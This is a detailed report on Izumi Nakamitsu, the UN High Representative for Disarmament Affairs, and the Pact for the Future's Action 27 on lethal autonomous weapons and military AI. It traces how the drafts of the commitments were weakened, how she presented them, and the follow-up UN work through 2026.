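# Izumi Nakamitsu and the Pact for the Future's commitments on autonomous weapons

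## Who is Izumi Nakamitsu, and what was the Summit of the Future?

The Pact for the Future is a political agreement that UN member states adopted on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future, a two-day meeting in New York. It covers development finance, peace and security, technology, young people and the reform of UN bodies. Action 27 of the pact deals with weapons that pick and attack targets on their own and with military uses of artificial intelligence. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's most senior disarmament official, had to present that commitment to governments and turn it into work for her office.

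### Nakamitsu's post

Nakamitsu, who is Japanese, became High Representative for Disarmament Affairs on 1 May 2017. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, chose her to succeed Kim Won-soo of South Korea (*Secretary-General Appoints Izumi Nakamitsu of Japan High Representative for Disarmament Affairs*). She had worked more on crises and peacekeeping than on arms control. According to *Izumi Nakamitsu*, a profile by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, she directed the Asia and Middle East division of the peacekeeping department from 2012 to 2014, then ran the crisis response unit of the UN Development Programme, and for a time advised on the follow-up to a summit on refugees and migrants. She still holds the disarmament post. *Hibakusha Calls for Continued Efforts for N-Arms Abolition* (Jiji Press, 2026) includes a photograph of her, identified by that title, at a press conference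 on 30 November 2026, the day the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons opened.

The High Representative runs the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and ranks as an Under-Secretary-General, an arrangement the General Assembly endorsed in resolution 61/257, according to the United Nations' *Financial, administrative and budgetary implications* (2008). The United Nations' *Organization of the Office for Disarmament Affairs* (2008) lists advising and assisting the Secretary-General as the office's first function. *United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA)* (2022), by GICHD, a Geneva demining centre, also lists support for the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. The office's Geneva branch serves as secretariat for meetings in Europe on disarmament treaties, according to *UN Office of Disarmament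 Affairs*, a profile by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

Delegations from member states negotiate texts and vote on them. Nakamitsu can brief the delegations, convene them, encourage them and provide reports, but she is not a negotiator. She also does not represent Japan, whose government sends its own diplomats.

Her office's work on a 2024 report on autonomous weapons is typical of the job. In resolution 78/241 of December 2023, the General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. UNODA wrote to every member state on 1 February 2024 and gathered the replies that came in by 25 May. The report was then issued under the Secretary-General's name, and the "I" in its conclusions refers to Guterres.

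### Autonomous weapons and military AI

A lethal autonomous weapons system is, roughly, a weapon that selects and attacks a target without any further human decision once someone has activated it. States have not agreed on a more exact definition. Some build on the working definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war. That definition is also based on the absence of human intervention after activation.

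States disagree about what should count as an autonomous weapon. In the United Nations report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), for which UNODA gathered replies, several states want to exclude certain air and missile defence systems. They point out that armed forces have used these systems for decades and that the software follows fixed rules, while newer systems work with probabilities. Several states also insist that token human input, such as a click that doesn't affect which target the machine attacks, is not enough. Some governments dispute the word "lethal" because they hold that whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it. The definition matters because a narrow one would exempt nearly every existing weapon from new rules, while a broad one would cover equipment that armies already own.

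Military AI is a different category from autonomous weapons, and for the most part a much wider one. It includes software that sorts intelligence, suggests options to a commander or plans fuel deliveries, none of which fires a weapon. The two categories overlap because AI makes much of the new autonomy possible. But autonomous weapons are not simply a subset of military AI, since at least one government told the UN that an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI.

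Diplomats also discuss military AI and autonomous weapons in different forums. *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) describes the Responsible AI in the Military Domain conference, which drew representatives of 90 countries to Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. The conference covered the full range of military AI and considered only voluntary measures. Sixty-one countries signed its "blueprint for action", and about 30, including China, did not. In separate talks on autonomous weapons, many governments were trying to write a treaty.

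### Geneva or New York

Those governments had argued mostly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons through separate protocols. Its members could therefore address autonomous weapons by adding another protocol. Argentina and twelve partners proposed a draft protocol in July 2022 and a revised version in May 2023.

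A Group of Governmental Experts, made up of government delegations, does the detailed work. By 2024 it had adopted 11 guiding principles, and many states had come to support what they call a two-tier approach, which would prohibit systems that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the others. In 2023 the treaty's members told the group to draw up, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" and to report to their review conference in 2026. An instrument can be any agreed text, from a binding treaty to a political declaration.

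Under the consensus rule, a single delegation can block a text. The group met from 26 to 30 August 2024, less than a month before the summit. Klare and Liang report that many delegations supported binding limits, that India, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed language they considered too restrictive, and that the session agreed on very little. The Brazilian delegation complained that the consensus rule "should not be an excuse to defeat the purpose of regulating the issue". Some delegations began discussing taking the matter to the General Assembly instead.

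Every UN member has a seat in the Assembly, and a majority can pass a resolution over the objections of the rest but cannot bind them. Any treaty negotiated through the Assembly would apply only to the states that joined it. One precedent is discouraging, because the nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks the Assembly convened that produced the nuclear ban treaty in 2017.

Supporters of the CCW have a point when they stress that the states with the most advanced capabilities take part in the Geneva group, and that a parallel process could split the effort. Other governments replied, in their submissions to Guterres, that talks elsewhere would include more countries and could feed into the group's work. The choice of forum is difficult because talks in Geneva might produce a weak text that the main military powers accept, or no text at all, while those powers might ignore a strong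 text negotiated in New York.

### Guterres's deadline

In July 2023, more than a year before the summit, Guterres used the policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace* to ask states to conclude a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026. It would ban those that no human controls or oversees and that nobody could use lawfully under international humanitarian law, the body of law that protects civilians and limits suffering in war. It would regulate all others. He made a joint appeal with the president of the ICRC that October, and repeated the 2026 deadline in the report on autonomous weapons dated 1 July 2024 and released on 6 August.

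The report draws on the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations. Most of it summarises what governments wrote, but the summary uses vague UN phrases such as "several States" and "the view was expressed", so readers cannot tell how many governments held each opinion. The annexes reproduce the submissions. According to Klare and Liang, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, reviewed them and found that 47 of the 58 submissions from states or groups of states favoured some form of prohibition or regulation.

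That is a large majority, but it is loosely defined, since a government can favour "some form of" regulation without wanting a treaty. The campaign listed seven countries, including major military powers, that opposed a treaty or were undecided: China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Governments that saw no need for new law argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. The submissions also included arguments for the weapons themselves, chiefly that greater precision could spare civilians and that machines could take risks in place of soldiers.

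Guterres saved his own opinion for the last section, where he called machines that are able and free to decide to kill people "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and wrote that international law should ban them. That goes further than his formal request, which, read strictly, covers only weapons that fail both a test of human control and a test of lawful use. A reluctant government could argue that a weapon failing only one test falls outside the request.

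He supported work on the issue in both Geneva and New York. He pressed the CCW's members to complete the expert group's mandate as soon as possible, invited other states to attend as observers, and encouraged the Assembly to keep the subject on its agenda. He also pointed to the coming Summit of the Future as a chance to build momentum towards a treaty by 2026.

### The summit and the vote

Guterres proposed the summit in *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report that grew out of the UN's 75th anniversary, and *A New Agenda for Peace* was one of the policy briefs that followed. In resolution 76/307 of 8 September 2022, the General Assembly decided that states would adopt a "concise, action-oriented" document agreed in advance by consensus. The ambassadors of Germany, Namibia, the Netherlands, Jamaica, Sweden and Zambia led about 18 months of talks on the Pact and its two annexes, one on digital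 cooperation and one on future generations. The talks were difficult and held behind closed doors, according to the *Summary report, 22–23 September 2024* (2024) from IISD, a Canadian-based institute that covers UN negotiations. The Assembly's president released the final drafts only on the eve of the summit.

Russia objected as soon as the summit opened. According to the verbatim record, the United Nations' *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), Russia's representative, Vershinin, protested that states had never negotiated the text paragraph by paragraph and that the promised consensus did not exist. He then introduced an amendment on behalf of Russia, Belarus and Nicaragua. Its main point was that the UN should not intervene in states' internal affairs, and he did not mention autonomous weapons when presenting it.

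The Assembly never voted on the amendment. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that members take no action on it, and Mexico and Cameroon supported the motion. Mexico's representative said that nobody had raised the text of the amendment during the negotiations. Venezuela's representative, also speaking for Iran and Syria, replied that the substance of the amendment had come up and that others had ignored it.

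The motion to set aside a Russian amendment passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against. China, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, while India, Israel and the United States voted in favour. Because the vote was only about the amendment, the 143 figure does not measure support for the Pact, let alone for its provisions on weapons.

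The president then asked whether he could take it that the Assembly wished to adopt the Pact. No state called for a vote, and the text became resolution 79/1. The United Nations' catalogue entry, *The Pact for the Future* (2024), reads "Adopted without vote". Kuramitsu (2024), in *World Leaders Adopt UN 'Pact for the Future'*, calls this approval by consensus, the usual shorthand. But Vershinin had announced that Russia would dissociate itself from the consensus if the amendment failed, and he singled out the provisions on disarmament. That reservation matters here because Russia is one of the states whose objection is enough to stop a text in the Geneva expert group.

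The Pact is not legally binding in the way a treaty is. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can only make recommendations to governments on a subject like this one; its binding decisions concern the UN's internal business, such as the budget. No state breaks international law by ignoring the Pact. Vershinin had an interest in playing it down when he called it "simply a declaration, and a very vague one at that", but he was right about its legal status. The Pact does have political weight, because other governments will quote it in later negotiations to any government that let it pass without dissociating itself.

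For the UN's own staff, however, a request from the Assembly to the Secretary-General is an instruction, and it can come with money. Just before the Assembly adopted the Pact, an official of the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, read out the paragraphs that would create new work. He said that one group of these paragraphs alone would need an extra $1.5 million to $1.8 million in 2025.

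## What does the Pact say about autonomous weapons and military AI?

The Pact's chapter on international peace and security (the United Nations' *Chapter II*) contains Actions 13 to 27, the last three of which deal with disarmament. In Action 25, governments recommit themselves to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, but their "immediate goal" is to remove the danger of nuclear war. A United Nations summary describes this as the first recommitment to nuclear disarmament in nearly 15 years. Action 26 covers most other weapons, including chemical and biological agents, small arms and ammunition. On biological weapons, governments agreed to develop measures "including possible legally binding measures", wording that does not appear in Action 27.

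Action 27 is short. In the adopted text, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*, it consists of an introductory paragraph and five lettered clauses:

- In clause (a), states promise further measures and "appropriate international negotiations" to prevent an arms race in outer space.
- Clause (b) deals with lethal autonomous weapons.
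- Clause (c) is about helping every state to use digital technology safely.
- In clause (d), on military AI, states say they will "continue to assess" existing and potential risks, along with possible opportunities, in consultation with "relevant stakeholders". That is the usual UN term for companies, researchers and campaigners.
- In clause (e), they ask the Secretary-General to go on reporting to them about new technologies and their effect on security and disarmament.

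The military AI clause names no forum, sets no deadline and requires no document. Clause (e) is the only one that assigns work to the UN's own staff, who must continue a report that already existed. The United Nations' *Action 27(e)*, a page that tracks progress on the clause, lists Nakamitsu's office as the lead. Action 27 was paragraph 48 of the United Nations draft before the Assembly, and the official who read out the paragraphs likely to need extra money did not mention it.

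### The clause on autonomous weapons

Much of clause (b) comes from the expert group's November 2023 mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (reproduced in United Nations, 2025). The phrases "without prejudging its nature" and "other possible measures" also come from that mandate. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, a newsletter from a disarmament group, governments did not let civil society follow the talks on the mandate. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, reports that the mandate runs for three years and that states had yet to decide which weapons to prohibit and which to restrict.

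The clause begins with a promise to "advance with urgency discussions" on these weapons, but it sets no deadline. Stop Killer Robots points out in *Pact for the Future directs states to advance discussions on killer robots* that the CCW's members had already told the expert group to finish "as soon as possible, preferably before the end of 2025". The older text was therefore more demanding on timing. The promise is also only to hold discussions, whereas the same governments were willing to write "negotiations" on outer space.

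The Pact directs the discussions to the expert group, which suited Russia because it can block the result there. When the First Committee voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons in November 2023, the Russian delegate objected that it was an attempt to undermine what states had built under the CCW, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). But the Pact's clause does not contain the word "only", and it does not prevent the General Assembly from taking up the subject as well.

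The Pact's phrase "with the aim to develop an instrument" goes beyond the group's mandate, which calls for elements. Elements are the components of a possible agreement, such as a definition or a prohibition, which negotiators would still have to turn into a text. An instrument is the agreed text itself. The Pact could not change the group's instructions, however, because only the CCW's members can do that. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" leaves the legal force of the text open.

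At the end of the clause, governments recognise that humanitarian law still applies in full to every weapon, including any autonomous weapon that a state might develop or use. The expert group had already gone further in May 2023, when it agreed that nobody may use autonomous weapons that are incapable of complying with that law. *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, by the weapons campaign group Article 36, dismissed that conclusion as circular, but the Pact does not include even that. A government that opposes a treaty can cite the Pact's sentence as evidence that existing law is enough, and a government that wants one can cite it against anybody who treats these weapons as unregulated.

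Besides adding urgency and the aim of a whole instrument, the Pact involved a larger group of governments. The CCW's members, usually represented by disarmament diplomats in Geneva, decided the 2023 mandate. The Pact came out of a summit of the entire UN membership, including states that have never joined the CCW.

### What would count as an instrument

The May 2024 United Nations draft of the Pact used "instrument" for both binding and non-binding texts, calling for negotiations on "legally-binding and non-legally binding instruments" for outer space.

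If the expert group agreed on a new protocol to the CCW, that would clearly satisfy clause (b). Under the group's mandate, as set out in its agenda (United Nations, 2024), delegations are to take account of "the example of existing Protocols".

A political declaration would also satisfy the clause. It would not be legally binding, but governments allowed for that when they declined to prejudge the nature of the text. The declaration would have to come from the Geneva group, though. If like-minded governments drafted one at their own conference, as happened with the Seoul blueprint on military AI, it would not satisfy the clause.

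It is doubtful whether guidelines would count as an instrument. The CCW's members endorsed the group's eleven guiding principles in November 2019, according to UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*. If those principles were an instrument, governments already had one five years before they promised to develop it. A delegation could reply that longer and more detailed guidelines would be different, or that guidelines fall under "other possible measures". But the clause joins the instrument and the other measures with "and", so on a strict reading guidelines alone would not fulfil all of it.

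Governments could say that they had kept their word even if the group produced no text, because they promised to advance discussions with an aim, which they can do without reaching it.

### How the wording changed

The ambassadors of Germany and Namibia, who co-facilitated the talks, circulated a "zero draft" on 26 January 2024. It drew on consultations in December and more than 80 written submissions, according to IISD's *Co-facilitators Present Zero Draft of Pact for the Future, Roadmap for Talks*. The zero draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) stayed close to Guterres's proposal on autonomous weapons. It would have committed states to conclude "without delay" a legally binding instrument containing the ban and regulation he had asked for.

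The first revision, dated 14 May, strengthened the text by setting a deadline of 2026 and widening the ban. The co-facilitators removed Guterres's test of lawful use, so that the ban would cover any autonomous weapon that selects targets and applies force without human control. IISD reports that they were aiming for "a high level of ambition".

By 17 July, the draft no longer included the treaty, the ban or the deadline. The second revision of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) removed the deadline and introduced the word "urgency", but states would only "advance with urgency discussions" through "the existing intergovernmental process". It still described the weapons of most concern as those that "select targets and apply force without human control or oversight" and cannot comply with humanitarian law.

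That description remained in the third revision, of 27 August, which went out under a silence procedure, meaning that the text would count as agreed unless a government objected by a deadline. UNESCO (2024), which was lobbying for better wording on culture, told governments that the deadline was 3 September and that they could send the co-facilitators their changes in writing. Governments were also discussing the weapons in Geneva that week, at a meeting of the expert group. According to the United Nations record, Vershinin mentioned at the summit that delegations had broken the silence, but he did not name them.

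The fourth revision of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), dated 13 September, no longer had the description. It had the final version of clause (b), which names the expert group and includes the sentence on humanitarian law. The drafts do not show who asked for the cut. Without the description, the adopted clause does not identify any kind of autonomous weapon, or any danger from one, that the instrument should address.

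The commitments on military AI and outer space changed as well:

| Text | Military AI | Outer space |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 26 January | Develop norms, rules and principles through a multilateral process | Develop norms, then launch negotiations on a treaty |
| First revision, 14 May | Establish "robust mechanisms", such as norms, rules and principles | Launch negotiations on binding and non-binding instruments |
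| Second revision, 17 July | "Identify and address" risks | Advance discussions, with a view to political commitments and binding instruments that include verification |
| Fourth revision, 13 September | "Identify and address" existing and potential risks | Advance negotiations, with the same view |
| Adopted text, 22 September | "Continue to assess" existing and potential risks | Advance negotiations, with no mention of binding instruments or verification |

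The draft Pact's language on military AI became weaker in two stages. It lost its mention of norms and rules in July, and its promise to "address" risks in the last days before the summit. That promise could have supported a later demand for rules, while the remaining promise to assess risks only commits states to study them. In those same days, the co-facilitators merged a separate action on digital technologies into what became Action 27. Most of the separate action's contents were dropped, including a promise to refrain from unlawful cyber operations that damage critical infrastructure.

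The heading changed too. In the May version, governments would "address the risks posed by emerging domains and technologies". The adopted heading puts opportunities first and refers only to risks "posed by their misuse", which does not obviously cover a weapon that works as its designers intended.

Some wording grew stronger during drafting. The outer space clause went from "discussions" in July to "negotiations" in September, although the final text no longer gave those negotiations a binding agreement as a goal. The July revision dropped "legally binding" from the clause on autonomous weapons but added the first mention of legally binding measures against biological weapons, so the drafters had no general objection to the phrase.

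### Criticism of the text, and the case for it

Stop Killer Robots welcomed the instruction to advance discussions urgently but called the result "significantly weaker than earlier drafts". It blamed "a tiny minority of states, including Russia, India, the UK, and the US". The drafts confirm that the text was weakened. Who was responsible is harder to confirm, because the talks were closed and the campaign was not neutral. But its account is consistent with the positions of those four governments, all of which it had counted as opposed to a treaty or undecided. The campaign also complained that the text did not reflect the majority who want a binding instrument.

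It also quoted Guterres, who told the summit that the Pact committed governments to steps to "govern the use of lethal autonomous weapons". That is a generous reading, since governments promised to discuss an instrument whose legal force is unknown.

Ireland told the First Committee in October 2024 that the Pact had "failed to restate the essential commitment" that human beings make decisions on lethal force and answer for them, as Acheson reports in *Genocide, Nuclear War, and AI Weapons Aren't Normal. Let's Shut It Down* (2024). It is hard to argue that the omission was unavoidable, because the expert group's report of September 2026 affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Egypt found a "low level of ambition" in the disarmament text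 as a whole, especially on nuclear weapons.

The text can be defended as the strongest available. According to the United Nations record, the Assembly's president told the summit that the documents "embody compromise on the part of all sides", and Mexico's representative called the draft the best result possible, though he admitted that his country would have liked amendments of its own. Mexico took a firm line on autonomous weapons, and three weeks later, in the First Committee, it attacked the claim that they would protect civilians by choosing targets better, Acheson reports. The defence has considerable merit, because governments had not agreed to the zero draft, which was the co-facilitators' proposal, and the Pact needed consensus, so a large majority in favour of regulation could not outvote the few who objected. Much of the criticism of clause (b) is therefore criticism of the consensus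 rule.

Vershinin argued that the Pact does not automatically create new mandates or obligations for states, which can come only from proper intergovernmental negotiations. He was largely right about Action 27. The expert group's mandate still comes from the 2023 CCW decision, and in the clauses on military AI and on the Secretary-General's report, governments agreed only to "continue" work already under way. Russia distanced itself even from this mild text, while India, the United Kingdom and the United States let it be adopted without asking for a vote.

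## How did Nakamitsu present the commitments?

Nakamitsu had been speaking about autonomous weapons for more than a year before governments adopted the Pact. Her requests depended largely on her audience. She relayed Guterres's call for a binding treaty to governments that already wanted one. She usually kept to requests that few delegations would oppose when she addressed the whole UN membership.

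### Before the summit

On 24 October 2023, Nakamitsu sent a video message on autonomous weapons and AI to the Inter-Parliamentary Union (UNODA, *Izumi Nakamitsu’s video message to the 147th Assembly of the Inter-Parliamentary Union*, 2023). Guterres and the president of the ICRC made their joint appeal the same month. In March 2024 she addressed the Geneva expert group, and UNODA's *The time to act is now* (2024) takes its title from her remarks.

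On 1 April 2024 Nakamitsu spoke at the opening of the annual session of the Disarmament Commission, a General Assembly body that makes recommendations on disarmament. According to the United Nations' *Warning Quantitative Arms Race Appears Imminent* (2024), she began with nuclear weapons, saying that the risk of their use was higher than at any time since the height of the cold war and that the nuclear-weapon states had a responsibility to lead on disarmament. She asked for much less on new technology, suggesting that the Commission could look for gaps in existing talks and consider how "common understandings" might help with military AI and armed drones. The agenda does not explain the difference, because the Commission had one working group on nuclear disarmament and another on emerging technologies that year.

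Sixteen days later she was more direct, in a video message to a conference on autonomous weapons in Freetown, Sierra Leone, for member states of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc. Conteh (2024), in *As it Ends 2-Day Conference in Freetown… ECOWAS Adopts Communiqué*, reports that she repeated Guterres's call for states to finish negotiating a binding instrument by 2026 and urged the West African governments to heed it. She also told them that autonomous weapons concerned every country, not only heavily armed ones, and that they should take part in the Geneva talks. Her audience already largely agreed with her. The conference's official theme included a "path towards the negotiation process of a legally binding instrument", and Sierra Leone's president said that his country had played a central part in drafting the Assembly's 2023 resolution on these weapons.

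allAfrica attributes a stronger claim to her, that autonomous weapons are already undermining human rights law. That claim is missing from Conteh's fuller account. Both reports are paraphrases, so this is weak evidence of what she said.

At the end of April she took part in a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) lists her on a panel about how to move forward, with the foreign ministers of Albania and Sierra Leone. She also opened a side event on legal reviews, which governments use to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. UNODA (2024) reports her estimate that only about 20 states conduct them. She proposed that governments share good practice and require manufacturers to carry out reviews too. UNODA's *Side event shines a light on the benefits of voluntary information sharing*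 (2024) reports that she returned to the subject in New York on 17 October and argued that voluntary exchanges of information could build confidence between states.

A UN official can safely endorse legal reviews. They apply existing law, so a government that opposes a treaty can support them. Two other speakers in Vienna pointed out the limits of these reviews. Georgia Hinds of the ICRC said a review cannot assess whether the law itself is adequate for new developments, and Richard Moyes, director of Article 36, said reviews should not replace prohibition and regulation.

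### The weekend of the summit

Guterres convened two "Action Days" for governments, campaigners and companies just before the summit. On 21 September, the day before the Pact's adoption, Nakamitsu opened an event called "Imagining Peace in a Digital World", which her office held with UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The organisers showed a video of three possible futures for international security in 2045, the UN's centenary year.

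According to UNODA's *Opportunities, risks and pathways to action for a more peaceful future* (2024), Nakamitsu called on governments, companies, researchers, local authorities and young people to work together to close gaps in governance. The challenges she named included "preventing the weaponization of new domains and technologies" and avoiding a digital divide. Her remarks came too late to influence the Pact's clause on autonomous weapons, and UNODA's account of them mentions neither these weapons nor the draft Pact.

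Guterres was much bolder after the adoption. He told the summit, as quoted by Stop Killer Robots, that governments had committed themselves to steps to "govern the use of lethal autonomous weapons". Governing the use of a weapon normally means setting rules for who may use it and how, and the Pact's clause adds no such rules to existing law. Guterres could defend the phrase by pointing to the word "steps", because urgent discussions might be a first step towards rules. Delegates who had followed the drafting would have understood that, but a member of the public could easily have concluded that governments had agreed to regulate the weapons.

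He was more careful in a May 2025 message to consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, which said that the Pact "underscores the need for urgency and action", according to the United Nations. The Pact itself uses the word "urgency", but "action" is a more generous description, since governments promised discussion.

News coverage of those consultations exaggerated the Pact in a different way. Global Issues' *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant* (2025) said the Pact included "a call to avoid the weaponization and misuse" of evolving weapons technologies. The heading of Action 27 does mention misuse, but in the clause on autonomous weapons governments do not promise to avoid developing or using any weapons.

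### The First Committee speech of October 2024

Nakamitsu addressed the First Committee on 7 October 2024, fifteen days after the Pact's adoption. The United Nations' *Nuclear Posturing Part of Discourse amid Emergence of New Theatres of War*, a press summary, paraphrases most of the speech. She warned that "the window for progress in disarmament seems to be shrinking" and turned first to nuclear weapons. She wanted faster implementation of existing commitments, immediate measures to prevent nuclear war, and an agreement among the nuclear-weapon states not to use nuclear weapons first. She then discussed chemical, biological and conventional weapons before reaching the subjects of Action 27.

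There she called on states to stop an arms race in outer space, to "urgently advance discussions" on autonomous weapons and to "address the potential risks" of new technologies. The first two requests follow the clauses of Action 27 in order and nearly word for word. The third is closer to the action's heading than to its clause on military AI, which only commits governments to "continue to assess" risks.

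Nakamitsu's request on autonomous weapons, as summarised, is weaker than the Pact because it leaves out the aim of developing an instrument. The summary also omits Guterres's 2026 deadline. A press officer may have shortened what she said, so these omissions are only weak evidence that she was being cautious.

She also said that the Pact offered hope that states could converge on disarmament. But states disagreed at the same meeting. Russia complained that the United States had not issued visas to several of its delegates, and asked the Committee to work informally until the issue was resolved. The Committee rejected the proposal by 52 votes to 10, with 63 abstentions. The United Nations reports that later that month Cameroon's representative also found "a ray of hope" in the Pact, but warned that its disarmament commitments "risk wasting away".

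On autonomous weapons in particular, governments had converged partly by deleting the most ambitious wording, and Russia still dissociated itself from the result.

### What she told a magazine

Nakamitsu was franker that autumn in an interview for Envoy Magazine's *Navigating the Future of Warfare*. She hoped that the Geneva talks would move on to "the negotiation of a legally binding instrument". She explained that the expert group had no mandate to negotiate, so states would have to change its mandate, and she hoped they would do so before 2026. When the interviewer asked whether the treaty might therefore miss Guterres's deadline, she said she thought states would probably not meet it, although she saw "a general movement towards that".

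She took the demand from Guterres's *A New Agenda for Peace*. She did not mention the Pact, which governments had adopted only weeks earlier. A likely reason is that its open wording did not help her argue for a binding treaty.

She also insisted that military AI and autonomous weapons were separate subjects, and compared AI to electricity, an "enabling technology" that armed forces can build into weapons. On military AI, she asked for responsible behaviour at every stage, from design and data collection to use. For example, she said that developers should not design systems for malicious purposes, and that nobody should test AI-enabled weapons in battle without ensuring that their use can comply with humanitarian law. These requests go considerably further than the Pact's promise to keep assessing risks. The interviewer objected that responsibility was also supposed to govern nuclear weapons,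 yet the nuclear threat remained. Nakamitsu replied that it was "a first step" and conceded that technology often develops faster than diplomatic talks.

Nakamitsu was firmest about keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, and she wanted all nuclear-weapon states to agree to this. She argued that AI would leave commanders less time to decide, and that often nobody can explain how an AI system reached its conclusion. She called letting algorithms decide whether people live or die "a moral line that we as humankind should not cross". But she also complained that people paid too little attention to AI's benefits, such as analysing satellite images to check that states are keeping to arms control agreements.

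### 2025 and 2026

Autonomous weapons took up a small part of Nakamitsu's public work in the year after the Pact. UNODA's *High Representative Statements* (2025), which runs to early September, lists 27 of her own statements. At least nine are about nuclear weapons or nuclear-weapon-free zones, and one, a video message to the expert group on 3 March, is about autonomous weapons. When the New York consultations on autonomous weapons opened on 12 May, her deputy, Adedeji Ebo, welcomed the delegates. She was opening a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction the same day, which may be the only reason she did not welcome them herself. Ebo also gave the concluding remarks on 15 May, according to UNODA's *Spotlights* (2025).

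Her foreword to the UN's Disarmament Yearbook dates from the same month. It singles out Actions 25 to 27 of the Pact but does not mention autonomous weapons or AI, which Action 27 covers.

She was more specific on 8 October 2025, in *Remarks to the Opening of the 80th Session of the First Committee* (2025). She again put nuclear weapons first, then military spending and new technology, but the passage on technology was about a third longer than the one on nuclear weapons. Much of it covered AI, armed drones and the use of digital technology in war. She welcomed the year's progress on autonomous weapons in the Assembly and in the expert group, and hoped that the group would produce "ambitious elements on concrete regulations".

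She chose her words carefully. "Elements" is the term in the expert group's mandate, so she was not asking the group to exceed its instructions, while "concrete regulations" showed that she wanted the elements to lead to rules. She did not say that the rules should be binding or repeat the 2026 deadline, which was by then less than fifteen months away. But in her next sentence she went beyond the Pact by calling for states to preserve human judgment and control in the use of force, a principle that governments had left out of Action 27.

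She named the Pact only once in that speech, when she told delegates that a report on military spending had been "mandated by your Pact for the Future". She also warned them that her office was short of money and could not deliver "the same for less", and asked them to weigh any new mandate against the office's resources.

Eight days later she spoke at the New York launch of a report by an expert commission on military AI, which grew out of the same series of conferences as the Seoul blueprint. In *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission* (2025) she praised the report's "critical guardrails" and red lines, including a ban on using AI to select and engage targets autonomously. She took "particular note" of the commissioners' call for a legally binding instrument to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons under human control. She also welcomed their proposal for a permanent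 dialogue among states on military AI, which Guterres had recommended as well. But she left governments to consider which recommendations to pursue at the UN, and she did not mention the Pact.

Nakamitsu sent the expert group another video message on 2 March 2026, according to UNODA's *High Representative Izumi Nakamitsu Delivers a Video Message* (2026). UNODA's *At a Time of Nuclear Uncertainty* summarises an interview she gave before that year's review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which she named new technologies as one of several strains on arms control, along with geopolitical tension and arms races.

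### Did she overstate the Pact?

Nakamitsu did not overstate the clause on autonomous weapons in her 2024 speech. She asked for the urgent discussions that governments had promised. Unlike Guterres, she did not suggest that they had begun to govern the weapons. Her remark about convergence was more optimistic than the evidence supported, but she expressed it as a hope.

She has good reason to be cautious. She serves all the member states, including those that oppose a treaty, and her office runs the secretariat for the Geneva talks. Delegations might trust that secretariat less if they saw her as an advocate for one side. Using language that states have already agreed to also strengthens a request, because a government can dismiss a treaty as Guterres's idea more easily than it can dismiss a promise it made itself, or at least let pass.

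Even so, she could go beyond what governments had agreed. In the same speech she asked the nuclear-weapon states for a no-first-use policy, which they had not agreed to. She could also have said, as she had in Freetown, that Guterres was calling for a treaty, without implying that all governments supported one. She may have been more careful because Austria was about to ask the First Committee to vote on a resolution to start informal consultations on autonomous weapons.

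## What followed in the UN's work on military AI?

The First Committee approved Austria's resolution on autonomous weapons on 5 November 2024, and the full General Assembly adopted it on 2 December as resolution 79/62. The United Nations record gives the Assembly vote as 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, and the United States voted in favour. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine among the states that abstained.

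Three weeks later the Assembly adopted another resolution, on the wider military uses of AI. The two subjects have had separate resolutions and meetings ever since.

### Two days in New York

In resolution 79/62 the Assembly called on the Geneva expert group to finish its work by the end of 2025 if possible. It also scheduled two days of informal consultations in New York to discuss Guterres's 2024 report on autonomous weapons. The consultations were open to all states and to campaigners, researchers and companies. Austria and its 27 co-sponsors sought to reassure governments that feared a rival forum by requiring the consultations to support the Geneva group's mandate and including a briefing by the group's chair.

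The resolution does not cite the Pact. Its preamble mentions Guterres's *A New Agenda for Peace*, his repeated calls for a treaty, and the Seoul conference on military AI, which ended twelve days before governments adopted the Pact. The sponsors could easily have added the Pact too. A likely reason they didn't is that it was little help to them, since it directs discussions to Geneva and does not mention a treaty. Although the Pact came before the resolution, the resolution grew out of the Assembly's 2023 request for Guterres's report.

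Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that 96 states attended the consultations in May 2025. This was the first meeting on autonomous weapons that the UN had been mandated to hold at its New York headquarters. Delegates discussed how police use of the weapons would affect human rights, and the danger that armed groups would obtain them. These subjects get little time in Geneva, where the talks concentrate on humanitarian law. Most governments still thought the CCW was the best forum, at least for now.

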